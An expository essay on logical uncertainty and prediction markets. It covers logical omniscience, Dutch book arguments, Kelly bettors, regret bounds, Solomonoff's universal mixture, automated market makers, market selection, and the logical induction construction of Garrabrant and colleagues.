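# Markets of computable traders as a model of bounded rationality and aggregation

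## Beliefs as prices and reasoners with limited computing power

Bounded rationality is the study of how a reasoner with limited time, memory and computing power should think and choose. One way to model such a reasoner is as a betting market. For every statement the reasoner might believe, the market has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability that the statement is true. The traders are computer programs, and those that predict well gain money, which gives their bets more effect on later prices. The same kind of market can pool the opinions of many separate forecasters, and part of the mathematics comes from that use.

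### Logical omniscience

Ordinary probability theory does not account for uncertainty about what follows from facts a person already knows, though such uncertainty is very common. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways of being unsure what a computer will output. A person may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on an unseen coin toss. Or a person may know the input and the program exactly but not have worked out the answer, as when the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. Thinking can reveal the digit but not the result of the coin toss, so beliefs about the digit should be able to change without any new observation.

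The axioms of probability do not allow this. They require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a truth of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be certain of the digit as well. If the claim is false, the same reasoning makes its negation certain. Either way, the axioms rule out a probability of 10% and permit only the beliefs a reasoner would hold after doing the calculation. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem at least as far back as the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

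Yet people routinely and sensibly hold the forbidden beliefs. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of digit number 10<sup>100</sup> of pi, which is too far out for anyone to compute in a reasonable time. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one tenth, although nothing random is involved. Similarly, before trying any divisors, mathematicians put the chance that a large number N is prime at about 1/ln N, which is roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10<sup>100</sup>.

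Yuan also explains how general the obstacle is. A model of a mathematical theory, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, is a structure in which all the theory's axioms hold. By a theorem that Yuan credits to Haim Gaifman, the probabilities that obey the axioms are exactly those that come from drawing a model at random. Every provable statement holds in every model, so it gets probability 1 however long its proof is. A reasoner with such probabilities can be unsure only about statements that can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms, so it can't be unsure about the digits of pi.

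The requirement does no harm in some settings. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) gives the example of estimating a coin's bias from twenty tosses, where anyone who understands the set-up can immediately see all the logical relations. It contrasts this with a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and has to check Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, which is true in all four rows of its table. A student who starts out unsure and grows more confident with each row seems perfectly rational, but the axioms require certainty before the student has checked the first row.

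### The Dutch book argument and limited bettors

Philosophers have tolerated this because there is a strong argument for the axioms. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, treated a degree of belief as a price at which its holder is willing to bet. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at those prices, that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its negation also to degree 0.51. That person will pay 51 cents for a $1 bet on each, $1.02 in all, but exactly one of the bets will pay out, so they are certain to lose 2 cents. Prices that add up to less than $1 also allow a sure loss, because someone who sells both bets at 45 cents takes in 90 cents and pays out $1. The general theorem is that any prices that violate the axioms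 are open to a Dutch book, and a converse theorem holds that prices that obey them are not.

The classical argument requires omniscience because it takes "whatever happens" to mean "in every logically possible world". Suppose the digit of pi is a 7, and a reasoner who has not computed it sells the $1 bet for 10 cents. The digit is a 7 in every logically possible world, so a bookmaker who knows it can lock in a sure loss of 90 cents for the reasoner with a single bet.

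In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard. As Pettigrew reconstructs it, the standard depends on which worlds count when we call a loss certain. If only the actual world counted, every losing bet would be irrational, which is absurd. Counting all logically possible worlds is less strict but still faults people for facts they could not yet see. Hacking instead counted the "personally possible" worlds, roughly those that the person has not yet ruled out by experience or reasoning. Someone who has not computed the digit has not ruled out a world where it is a 3, so selling at 10 cents is no longer a certain loss. Hacking also restricted the bookmaker, since a fair opponent knows no more than the person betting. In the narrow sense of knowledge used here, someone can know p and know that p implies q, yet not know q because they have never put the two together.

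In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Eells objected that Hacking's standard is too lenient. If I have not noticed that my two prices add up to 1.02, then an opponent limited to my knowledge has not noticed either, and I count as rational. Under that standard, people are at fault only if they already know that their beliefs are inconsistent. Eells also objected to Daniel Garber's alternative, which requires omniscience about one part of logic (the part built from "and", "or", "not" and "if") and excuses ignorance elsewhere. Some truths in that part are enormously long, while "for all x, if Fx then Fx" is obvious but lies outside it. Eells concluded that the line between required knowledge and excused ignorance should follow the complexity of the logical facts, or that rationality might come in degrees according to where the line falls for a given person. He did not try to construct the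 measure of complexity that this would need.

Pettigrew keeps Hacking's standard and handles the lazy reasoner separately, using Good's theorem on the value of information to determine when a person deserves criticism for not having thought further. Garrabrant and colleagues instead keep the idea of a limited bookmaker and set the limit by computing time, so their reasoner has to be safe only against betting strategies that an efficient program can produce. This answers much of Eells's complaint, since the limit no longer depends on what the reasoner happens to have noticed. It does not fully meet his request, because the limit sorts betting strategies rather than logical facts, and it applies to an endless run of bets, in which a reasoner may lose some money to an efficient bettor and still meet the standard. It therefore does not determine how confident the logic student should be halfway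 down the truth table.

There is some reason to think the weaker rule is strong enough. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 requirements that they or earlier writers had placed on this kind of reasoning, designed their criterion to meet two of them, and proved that it also meets ten others.

### The parts of the market

A *share* in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Its *price* is what it costs now, which is also the market's probability for the statement. If a share costs 40 cents, the market's probability is 40%, and a trader who thinks the probability is 50% expects to make 10 cents per share. *Resolution* is the event or judgement that fixes what the share pays, such as the official count for an election result or a proof or disproof for a mathematical statement. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a slow theorem-prover that by day n has published every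 theorem with a proof of at most n characters. A good reasoner's prices should be accurate well before this prover settles the statements.

A *trader* is a program that uses the day's prices and their history to calculate how much of each share to buy or sell. If it buys 3 shares at 40 cents and sells 2 shares of another kind at 30 cents, it spends a net 60 cents. One of the simplest traders in *Logical Induction* compares the price of a statement with the price of its double negation ("it is not the case that it is not the case that ..."). When one costs 40 cents and the other 50, this trader buys a tenth of a share of the cheaper one and sells a tenth of a share of the more expensive one. It makes 1 cent, and the later payments cancel because the two statements always have the same truth value. If the market never corrects such gaps, the trader can keep making money forever. This is the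 basic mechanism by which traders force prices to be consistent with logic.

The *market maker* sets the prices and takes the other side of every trade. If traders buy 10 shares from it at 40 cents each, it receives $4. It then owes $10 if the statement is true, for a loss of $6, and nothing if the statement is false, for a gain of $4. A trader's *wealth* is what it has left to bet with. A trader with $1 that buys one share at 40 cents ends with $1.60 if the statement is true and 60 cents if it is false. With $1.60, it can bet more next time and so move the price further.

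Computer scientists usually define "efficient" as running in *polynomial time*. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its task, which for a trader means a fixed power of the day number n. On day 100, a program that takes n² steps takes 10,000, while one that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps takes more than 10<sup>30</sup>. The limit is loose enough that by day n a polynomial-time trader can compute the nth digit of pi, so the digits that stay uncertain are much further out, such as digit number 10<sup>n</sup>. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for mathematical convenience, and they note that a stricter bound such as n² would give a less capable reasoner that runs faster.

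A *scoring rule* measures how good prices are as forecasts by assigning each a penalty once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if forecasters expect the smallest penalty when they report what they really believe. The *logarithmic score*, or log loss, is the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 80% receives a penalty of 0.22 if the event occurs and 1.61 if it does not. Someone who believes 80% and reports it expects a penalty of 0.500. Reporting 90% raises that to 0.545, and reporting 70% raises it to 0.526. A penalty equal to the distance between forecast and outcome is not proper, because the same person expects 0.32 from reporting 80% but only 0.20 from reporting 100%.

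*Regret* is how much worse a forecaster's total score is than that of the best member of some comparison class. If a market's log loss over 100 questions adds up to 52 and its best trader's adds up to 50, the market's regret is 2. Because regret is relative, a market can have almost no regret and still predict badly if all its traders do.

### One mind or many forecasters

The market can be read in two ways, which lead to different questions. In the first, that of Garrabrant and colleagues, the whole market is a model of one bounded mind. The prices are the mind's beliefs, and the mind is also the market maker, so it must buy and sell at its own prices and bear any loss. The traders stand for every efficient way of spotting a mistake. They need no private information, and they differ in which patterns they look for and what they use their computing time for. The question in this reading is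 whether any trader could keep making money indefinitely.

The other reading treats the market as a way to pool existing forecasters who have their own beliefs. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, start from the familiar finding that a market price predicts better than the average participant. They then ask how it compares with the best participant, and measure the gap as regret under the logarithmic score. In their market, an auctioneer with no money at stake, rather than a market maker, finds the price at which purchases and sales balance. They assume that participants take this price as given, without inferring from it what others know. This assumption is harmless when the traders are programs written to behave this way, but it may well fail for people or for programs that pursue their own aims.

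The two readings have partly separate origins. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method for predicting a sequence of symbols by averaging over all computable predictors, with more weight on the simpler ones. No computer can fully carry out the method, but it set the pattern of considering every program and weighting each by its success. Game-theoretic probability, which Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk developed from the 1990s onwards, rebuilt much of probability theory as a game between a forecaster and a bettor. In that theory, an event has probability zero if some bettor who never risks bankruptcy would become infinitely rich if it happened. This requires no assumption about where the outcomes come from. In 2012 Beygelzimer and colleagues connected betting to the study of regret. Four years later Garrabrant and colleagues described their work both as a Solomonoff-style approach to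 uncertainty about logic and as an extension of the 2012 market to a case where the events are all the sentences of a formal language.

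## How wealth turns a betting market into a weighted mixture of experts

A trader that gives an event an 80% chance, and can buy $1 shares in it at 50 cents, expects to make 60 cents on every dollar it spends. If it maximises expected profit, it will spend everything it has, so a single failed bet will bankrupt it, and its chance of getting through ten such bets is only about 11%. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out that a trader can avoid this by maximising the expected logarithm of its wealth instead. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a trader that follows Kelly's rule never stakes everything on an outcome it considers uncertain.

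When a Kelly bettor's probability p is higher than the share price m, it stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its wealth, which is 60% in the example. A win multiplies its wealth by 1.6 and a loss multiplies it by 0.4, so eight wins in ten bets turn $1 into $6.87. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that over an endless series of bets, a Kelly bettor ends up richer, with probability 1, than an otherwise identical bettor who uses a different rule.

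### The price as an average of beliefs

The same bet is simpler to describe if the market also sells "no" shares, which pay $1 if the event does not happen and cost 1 − m. A Kelly bettor can then put all its wealth into shares, and its best split matches its own probabilities, with a fraction p on "yes" and 1 − p on "no", whatever the price. (If it puts a fraction a on "yes", its expected log wealth is p ln(a/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − a)/(1 − m)) plus a constant, and this sum is largest at a = p.) With $1 and a belief of 80%, the trader buys 1.6 "yes" shares for 80 cents and 0.4 "no" shares for 20 cents. It ends with $1.60 if the event happens and 40 cents if it doesn't, as before.

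This makes the market's price easy to find. Let w<sub>i</sub> be trader i's share of all the money and p<sub>i</sub> its probability for the event, and choose units so that the total is $1. All the money goes into shares, and all of it has to come back out whichever way the event goes, so there must be exactly one "yes" share and one "no" share. The traders together spend w<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ... on the single "yes" share, and that sum is therefore its price:

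m = w<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ...

In other words, the price is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth.

Trader i spent w<sub>i</sub>p<sub>i</sub> on "yes" shares at a price of m, so it holds w<sub>i</sub>p<sub>i</sub>/m of them. If the event happens, each share pays $1, and the trader's wealth is multiplied by p<sub>i</sub>/m. If the event does not happen, the factor is (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)/(1 − m). In both cases, the factor is the trader's probability for the actual outcome divided by that outcome's price.

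This update is Bayes' rule. Suppose someone thinks that exactly one trader has the right probabilities, and that it is trader i with probability w<sub>i</sub>. Their forecast for the event is the weighted average m. If the event happens, their probability for trader i becomes w<sub>i</sub>p<sub>i</sub>/m, which is also trader i's new share of the wealth. No participant has to do this calculation or know what the others believe, because the payouts have the same effect.

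Three traders have $100 each and assign an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The price is 53.3 cents. The first trader has a net stake of $78.57 on the event, and the other two have net stakes of $6.25 and $62.50 against it. The event happens, so the first trader wins the $68.75 that the others staked. The table shows each trader's share of wealth after this round and after a second round in which the event does not happen, assuming their beliefs stay the same.

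| | Belief | Share at the start | Share after the event happens | Share after it then fails to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trader | 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.5625 | 0.180 |
| Second trader | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.3125 | 0.500 |
| Third trader | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.125 | 0.320 |
| Next price | | 0.533 | 0.6875 | 0.476 |

The price moved from 0.533 to 0.6875 and then down to 0.476 although nobody changed their mind. Only the weights changed.

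Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated this with 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and had fixed beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The event they bet on had a true probability of 0.5. Over 150 rounds, the price closely tracked the observed frequency of the event. In one run the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and the richest traders then had beliefs near two thirds. The whole distribution of wealth matched the posterior of a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior over the event's probability. After the event has happened k times in n rounds, such a Bayesian forecasts (k + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 11/17, or about 65%.

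### The regret bound

Reading wealth as a Bayesian probability makes sense if one of the traders really is right. The more useful result needs no such assumption. Over many rounds, trader i's wealth gets multiplied by its probability for each outcome that occurred and divided by the price of each. The logarithms of these factors add up to the difference between two total log losses. If L is the market's total and L<sub>i</sub> is trader i's, the trader's final share of wealth is

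w<sub>i</sub> × e<sup>L − L<sub>i</sub></sup>.

No trader can own more than all the money, so this is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives

L − L<sub>i</sub> ≤ ln(1/w<sub>i</sub>).

The left side is the market's regret to trader i. With 1,000 equally rich traders, the market's total log loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. This bound does not depend on the number of rounds, and it holds even if an adversary who knows the traders' methods picks the outcomes.

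The formula also gives the exact regret, which is the logarithm of the factor by which the trader's share has grown. In the example, the second trader's log loss over the two rounds is 1.386 and the market's is 1.792. The difference of 0.405 is the logarithm of 1.5, and this trader's share grew by that factor, from a third to a half. The bound was ln 3, or 1.099. The market does worse than a trader only if that trader's share grows, and a larger share brings the price closer to the trader's belief.

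### Infinitely many traders

The bound depends on the starting share of the trader in question, not on the number of traders. The list of traders can therefore be infinite, provided that their starting shares add up to 1. The shares of an infinite list can't all be equal, so the traders must be ranked in some way, but the bound can still be small for a trader far down the list if the shares shrink slowly. If trader number i starts with a share of 1/2<sup>i</sup>, the regret to trader 1,000 is at most 693. If the shares are 1/(i(i + 1)), which also add up to 1, the regret is at most 13.8.

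Solomonoff's method applies this to every computable predictor. Each one starts with a share of 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. These shares add up to at most 1 if no complete program in the programming language is the beginning of another. The resulting weighted average is the *universal mixture*. Its regret relative to any computable predictor is at most K ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit of that predictor's shortest program.

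In 1978 Solomonoff also proved a bound on the mixture's errors. Suppose the data come from a computable probability distribution whose program is K bits long. If the squared difference between the mixture's forecast and the true probability is summed over infinitely many rounds, the expected total is at most (K ln 2)/2. For a 1,000-bit program this is about 347, so the expected number of rounds in which the forecast is off by more than 0.1 is below 35,000. This is a strong guarantee for a method that starts with no information about the source, but it does not ensure fast learning. The bounds also depend on the programming language. Switching to another language changes each K by at most a fixed amount, but the theory does not limit how large that amount can be.

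The universal mixture is not computable, and the regret bound gives a short proof. Suppose some program did compute the mixture's forecasts. A second program could then generate a sequence by always choosing an outcome to which the mixture assigns no more than half the probability. The mixture would have a log loss of at least ln 2 in every round. But the sequence is computable, so one of the predictors in the mixture forecasts it perfectly and has zero loss. The mixture's regret to that predictor would grow without limit, which contradicts the bound.

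No procedure can separate the programs that always produce a forecast from those that sometimes run forever, so Solomonoff's construction includes both. A computer can approximate the resulting mixture from below by running more programs for longer, but it can never determine how close the approximation is. Any market that a computer can run has to exclude some computable traders, usually by limiting their running time, and even then running all the remaining traders takes a lot of computation.

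### Other scores and changing populations

Multiplying wealth by p<sub>i</sub>/m is the right update for the logarithmic score. In 1990 Vovk published the *aggregating algorithm*, which generalises this update to other scores. It multiplies each expert's weight by e<sup>−η × loss</sup>, where η is a fixed learning rate. To make a forecast, it sets a target loss for each possible outcome, equal to −1/η times the logarithm of the weighted average of e<sup>−η × loss</sup> over the experts. It then looks for a single forecast whose loss under each outcome is no more than the target for that outcome. If such a forecast always exists, the regret to an expert with starting weight w<sub>i</sub> is at most (1/η) ln(1/w<sub>i</sub>). With the logarithmic score and η = 1, the algorithm is the Kelly market.

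For the squared error of a forecast of a yes-or-no event, η can be as high as 2, which halves the bound. With the three traders above, the target losses are 0.238 if the event happens and 0.276 if it does not. A forecast of 0.519 meets both targets, with losses of 0.231 and 0.269. So the best way to pool the same opinions depends slightly on the score, and squared error gives 0.519 here instead of 0.533. For some scores, no suitable forecast exists at any learning rate. One such score is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, for which the unavoidable regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

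The same reasoning works when nobody knows how many traders there are. Suppose a group of traders starts with a combined share ε of the wealth, and each of them has a total loss of at most L\*. The group can't end up with more than all the money, so the market's loss is at most L\* + ln(1/ε). If all traders start with equal wealth and one in a thousand is good, the bound exceeds L\* by ln 1,000, whether there are a thousand traders or a billion. Alexey Chernov and Vovk proved in 2010 that a bound of this kind, which depends on the fraction of good experts and not on the total number, can also be achieved for losses where the simple argument fails.

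Traders can also arrive late. A trader that sits out a round keeps its wealth, just as it would if it agreed with the price. A trader that starts with some wealth and sits out the first 99 rounds therefore has the same regret bound as the others, counted from round 100.

A continuous range of traders is different because no single trader has a positive share of the wealth. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) discusses this case for a Bayesian who considers every distribution in a d-dimensional set. After T rounds, the regret is about (d/2) ln T if the outcomes come from a steady random process, and at most d ln T if they do not. The regret keeps growing because the Bayesian has to estimate the best distribution ever more precisely.

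### Automated market makers and exponential weights

The Kelly market needs an auctioneer who brings all the traders together in each round. Many real prediction markets instead use an automated market maker that will trade with anyone at any time. The best known is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson designed. For an event with N possible outcomes, let q<sub>i</sub> be the number of shares in outcome i that traders hold. The market maker keeps track of a cost function

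C(q) = b ln(e<sup>q<sub>1</sub>/b</sup> + ... + e<sup>q<sub>N</sub>/b</sup>),

and anyone who changes the holdings pays the change in C. The price of a very small purchase of outcome i is

e<sup>q<sub>i</sub>/b</sup> / (e<sup>q<sub>1</sub>/b</sup> + ... + e<sup>q<sub>N</sub>/b</sup>).

These prices are always positive and add up to 1. The constant b determines how much money it takes to move them.

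With two outcomes and b = 100, the price starts at 50 cents. Someone who buys 50 "yes" shares pays $28.09 and moves the price to 62.2 cents. If "yes" occurs, the buyer gains $21.91, which is b times the logarithm of 0.622/0.5. The profit on any trade is likewise b times the logarithm of the ratio of the new price to the old price for the outcome that occurs. A trader who considers only the current trade therefore maximizes its expected profit by moving the prices to its own probabilities. The market maker's total loss can't exceed b ln N, here $69.31, however many people trade.

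Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, showed that such a market maker is mathematically equivalent to an algorithm for learning from experts. In each round, the learner spreads its weight over N experts, each expert suffers a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner's loss is the weighted average of theirs. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret per round goes to zero. To turn a market maker into such an algorithm, Chen and Vaughan set up an imaginary market with one outcome for each expert. Whenever an expert suffers a loss, a trader sells shares in its outcome in proportion to the loss. The resulting prices are the learner's weights for the next round.

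With the LMSR, an expert with total loss L<sub>i</sub> has weight proportional to e<sup>−ηL<sub>i</sub></sup>. This is a standard algorithm called Weighted Majority, or *exponential weights*. A trader's wealth in the Kelly market follows the same pattern and is proportional to w<sub>i</sub>e<sup>−L<sub>i</sub></sup>.

Chen and Vaughan's regret bound is √(2BφT), where B is the most the market maker can lose and φ measures how quickly trades move its prices. For the LMSR, B is b ln N and φ is 2/b, so b cancels and the bound is 2√(T ln N). For N = 10 experts and T = 10,000 rounds, this is about 303, or 0.03 per round. Making prices respond less to trades gives a more stable learner, but it also lets the market maker lose more to informed traders. In the extreme case of instability, the learner puts all its weight on whichever expert has done best so far. If two experts take turns being wrong,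 it can pick the wrong one every time.

The result extends beyond the LMSR to every market maker with a convex cost function. Each corresponds to an algorithm that minimises past losses plus a penalty for extreme weights, and choosing the cost function amounts to choosing the penalty. For example, a market maker based on the quadratic score corresponds to online gradient descent.

Chen and Vaughan suggest that this helps to explain why prediction markets are accurate, but the explanation is only partial. In their correspondence, the experts are the market's outcomes, not its traders, and the losses are the trades. The theorem therefore shows that prices respond to trades in a stable and sensible way, but not that they do nearly as well as the best trader. An LMSR market maker adjusts prices in the same way after a purchase of 50 shares whether the buyer has been right a hundred times or never.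 A trader's record affects the price only through how much money the trader has left, so the explanation also has to assume that traders have limited budgets and bet sensibly.

The market maker's aims also affect prices. *Online Learning in Betting Markets* (Zhu, Soen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a bookmaker who sets prices to maximise profit from Kelly bettors. In one of its examples, the bettors are polarised, but their average belief is 0.5 and the bookmaker agrees with it. The bookmaker's best prices are then 70.7 cents for one outcome and 63.4 cents for the other. These prices add up to $1.34, and even when rescaled to add up to $1, they imply a probability of about 0.53 for the first outcome instead of 0.5.

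### Traders that bet less than Kelly's rule

Many gamblers consider Kelly's rule too risky and stake only a fixed fraction λ of what it prescribes. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that a trader betting this way behaves exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose probability is λp + (1 − λ)m, where p is the trader's own probability and m is the market price. So λ works as a measure of confidence, and the price becomes an average of beliefs weighted by wealth times λ.

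This can be sensible because the crowd is hard to beat. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite an online sports forecasting contest in which the plain average of all entries beat 99.7% of the participants. They propose that traders learn λ by treating themselves and the market as two experts. By the regret bound, a trader that starts with half its weight on each can lose at most half its wealth.

When they repeated their simulation with λ = 0.2 for all 100 traders, the price stayed volatile instead of settling down with the observed frequency. It closely followed a frequency that discounts old rounds by 4% per round, so a round's weight halves after about 17 more rounds. They chose the 4% by hand to fit the curve and did not prove the relationship. Wealth also stayed more evenly spread than it would have under Bayes' rule.

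Kets, Pennock and colleagues (2014), in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied what happens to such markets in the long run. In their main example, an event has a true probability of 0.6, and two traders who never learn believe it is 0.3 and 0.8. If both follow Kelly's rule in full, the second trader ends up with all the money, because a forecast of 0.8 has a lower expected log loss than one of 0.3. The price therefore converges to 0.8, although a fixed 40/60 split of the wealth would have kept it at the true probability of 0.6.

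This is consistent with the regret bound, which compares the market with each trader separately, not with the best blend of them. The market did almost as well as the better of the two traders. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that when a market selects the single most accurate trader, it loses whatever it could have gained from opposite biases cancelling out.

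When Kets and colleagues had two traders stake 1% of the Kelly amount instead of all of it, both survived, and the average price over the last 10,000 of 100,000 rounds matched the true probability. They found the same with three traders and with very risk-averse traders. The price matches only if the true probability lies between the traders' beliefs. For two traders, they proved that if it lies outside that range, the trader whose belief is nearer ends up with all the wealth, however small the bets are.

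For the other case, they did not prove that the price converges to the truth, but conjectured that it does when bets shrink towards zero. Bottazzi and Giachini (2019), in *Far from the madding crowd*, later found that with fractional Kelly bettors, prices do not converge to the true probability even on average, except in special cases. They also found, however, that when several traders survive, the average price is closer to the truth, as measured by information loss, than any one trader's belief. Cautious betting therefore seems to help a market with few, stubborn traders, without making its prices exact.

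A market of programs can also solve this problem by including more traders. If one of them assigns probability 0.6, full Kelly betting will shift wealth to it. The universal mixture contains a trader for every computable probability, as well as traders that blend the forecasts of others. The drawback of including them is that each trader starts with a smaller share of the wealth.

### Which traders survive

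Since the 1950s, economists have studied whether markets favour traders with accurate beliefs, as the market selection hypothesis claims. Some defended the assumption that investors are rational by arguing that irrational ones would lose their money and disappear.

Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) summarises an early formal result that Lawrence Blume and David Easley published in 1992. If all traders save the same fraction of their wealth, those who maximise expected log wealth eventually own everything. If none of them maximises expected log wealth, the most accurate traders need not win. Sandroni then let traders choose how much to save and found that, among equally patient traders, the accurate ones prosper and drive out the others.

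Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a wide class of economies with *complete* markets, meaning that traders can bet separately on every possible outcome. In these economies, survival depends only on patience and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk. This is compatible with Kets and colleagues' finding that cautious traders can survive with inaccurate beliefs, because those traders apply a fixed rule one round at a time, while Blume and Easley's plan their saving and betting over an infinite future. Programs in a betting market could be of either kind, but simple ones are more like the traders of Kets and colleagues.

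A patient trader can drive out a less patient one whose beliefs are more accurate. In Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006), an incomplete draft covering independent repeated events, a trader's survival index is the logarithm of its discount factor (the value it puts on consumption next period relative to this one) minus the relative entropy of its beliefs (the expected extra log loss per round from those beliefs being wrong). A trader whose index is below the highest one vanishes. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.5. A trader who knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95 will lose everything to one who believes 0.57 and has a discount factor of 0.96, and the price will go to 0.57. Programs that spend their winnings only on bets are all equally patient, so this failure should not affect them.

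The draft also covers the case where two traders' beliefs are equally accurate. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and two equally patient traders believe 0.4 and 0.6. The log of their wealth ratio then moves as a random walk. If they start with equal wealth and the event has happened six more times than it has failed to happen, the second trader is 11 times as rich as the first and the price is about 0.58. The walk will later go even further the other way, so both traders survive and the price keeps swinging between their beliefs forever.

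Selection is less reliable when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe how overly optimistic traders can push an asset's price so high that rational traders prefer to consume now and save little. The rational traders are choosing correctly by their own standards, but their wealth shrinks as a result, while the optimists' grows.

Easley and colleagues relate traders' wealth to their regret. At any time, the logarithm of the ratio of two traders' wealth equals the difference between their regrets, plus a constant for their starting wealth. So a trader survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every rival's. This is much stricter than the usual standard for learning algorithms, by which regret that grows like ln T is excellent. If one trader's regret grows like ln T and another's like half that, the ratio of the first's wealth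 to the second's falls as 1/√T. After 10,000 rounds the first has about a hundredth of the second's wealth, ignoring the constant, and its share keeps shrinking toward zero.

A Bayesian who considers finitely many models, one of them correct, has bounded expected regret and so drives such learners out of the market. But if every model on the list is even slightly wrong, the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to T and a no-regret learner takes all the Bayesian's money. The same happens if the Bayesian makes small random errors in weighing new data against old beliefs.

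Because its prices follow Bayes' rule, the market as a whole also adapts slowly when the world changes. Suppose two equally rich traders assign an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and it happens in 80 of the first 100 rounds. The first trader is then 4<sup>60</sup> times as rich as the second. If the frequency now drops to 20%, it takes another 100 rounds for their wealth to become equal again, and the price stays near 0.8 for most of that time. Easley and colleagues propose a modified update that keeps every model's weight from getting too small. Its regret stays constant if nothing changes and grows only like ln T if something does. In a betting market, the equivalent would be a small subsidy to the poorest traders. A large enough population can also include traders that switch from one forecast to another at a given time, though each starts with little money.

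These results all assume that a trader's bets come from a probability. But a program can also trade purely in response to prices, like the trader that compares the price of a statement with that of its double negation. Such a trader has no probability to include in the average, so a market that allows it needs another way to set prices.

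## Building a market that holds infinitely many computable traders

Garrabrant and colleagues calculate prices instead of holding an auction. Each day, every trader submits a formula that gives the number of shares it will buy or sell at any possible prices. Their algorithm adds up the formulas and searches for prices at which the combined trade cannot gain more than a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true. A single computer program simulates the traders, the market maker and the accounts, and outputs a list of prices for each day.

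### Statements, worlds and strategies

A *deductive process* is a program that produces a finite list of accepted statements each day, where each list includes every statement from the earlier lists. One example is the slow theorem-prover, which gets to longer proofs on later days. Another is a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs.

A *world* assigns "true" or "false" to every statement in the language. A world is *plausible* on day n if it assigns "true" to everything the theorem-prover has published by then and treats "and", "or", "not" and "if" correctly. It does not have to respect any deeper logic, so until the theorem-prover publishes that no number is both even and odd, there are plausible worlds in which the 87,653rd digit of pi is both. For any finite set of statements, a computer can use a finite truth table to find which combinations of "true" and "false"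 are still plausible.

Plausible worlds are a mechanical version of Hacking's personally possible worlds, in which what the theorem-prover has published replaces what a person has noticed. Their definition also assumes the same part of logic that Garber assumed. Eells's objection about enormously long truths has less force here, because the algorithm uses plausible worlds only to value the traders' holdings, and the prices on any given day may violate even simple logic.

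A *trading strategy* for day n is a list of statements, each with a formula for the number of shares to buy. A negative number means a sale. The formulas can use rational numbers and any prices up to and including day n, and can combine them by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing by a number that is at least 1. For example, a formula might be the price of A on day 6 minus the price of B on day 7, in dollars, or zero if the difference is negative. If those prices are 50 and 20 cents, the formula gives 0.3 shares.

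A trader outputs one such strategy for each day, and it is efficiently computable if it does so in polynomial time. It doesn't need the day's prices as input, because the formulas specify a trade for every possible set of prices.

### Exploitation

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share each day. The theorem-prover publishes the statement on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and its shares are still worthless in some plausible worlds, so its net worth could be as low as −$4.50. From day 10 on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world. By day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead, although it never risked more than $4.50.

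Garrabrant and colleagues generalise from this case. They say that a trader *exploits* a market if the set of its plausible net worths is bounded below but not above. This set contains the value of the trader's cash and shares on each day, in each world that is plausible on that day.

A trader must meet both halves of the definition to exploit the market. Suppose a trader pays 50 cents every day for a share in a statement that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Its gains grow forever in some plausible worlds, but its losses grow forever in others, so it does not exploit the market.

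A trader can also exploit a market using only shares that never resolve. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the theorem-prover publishes "A or B", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares together are worth at least $10. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat this without limit. The market therefore has to price A and B consistently with each other.

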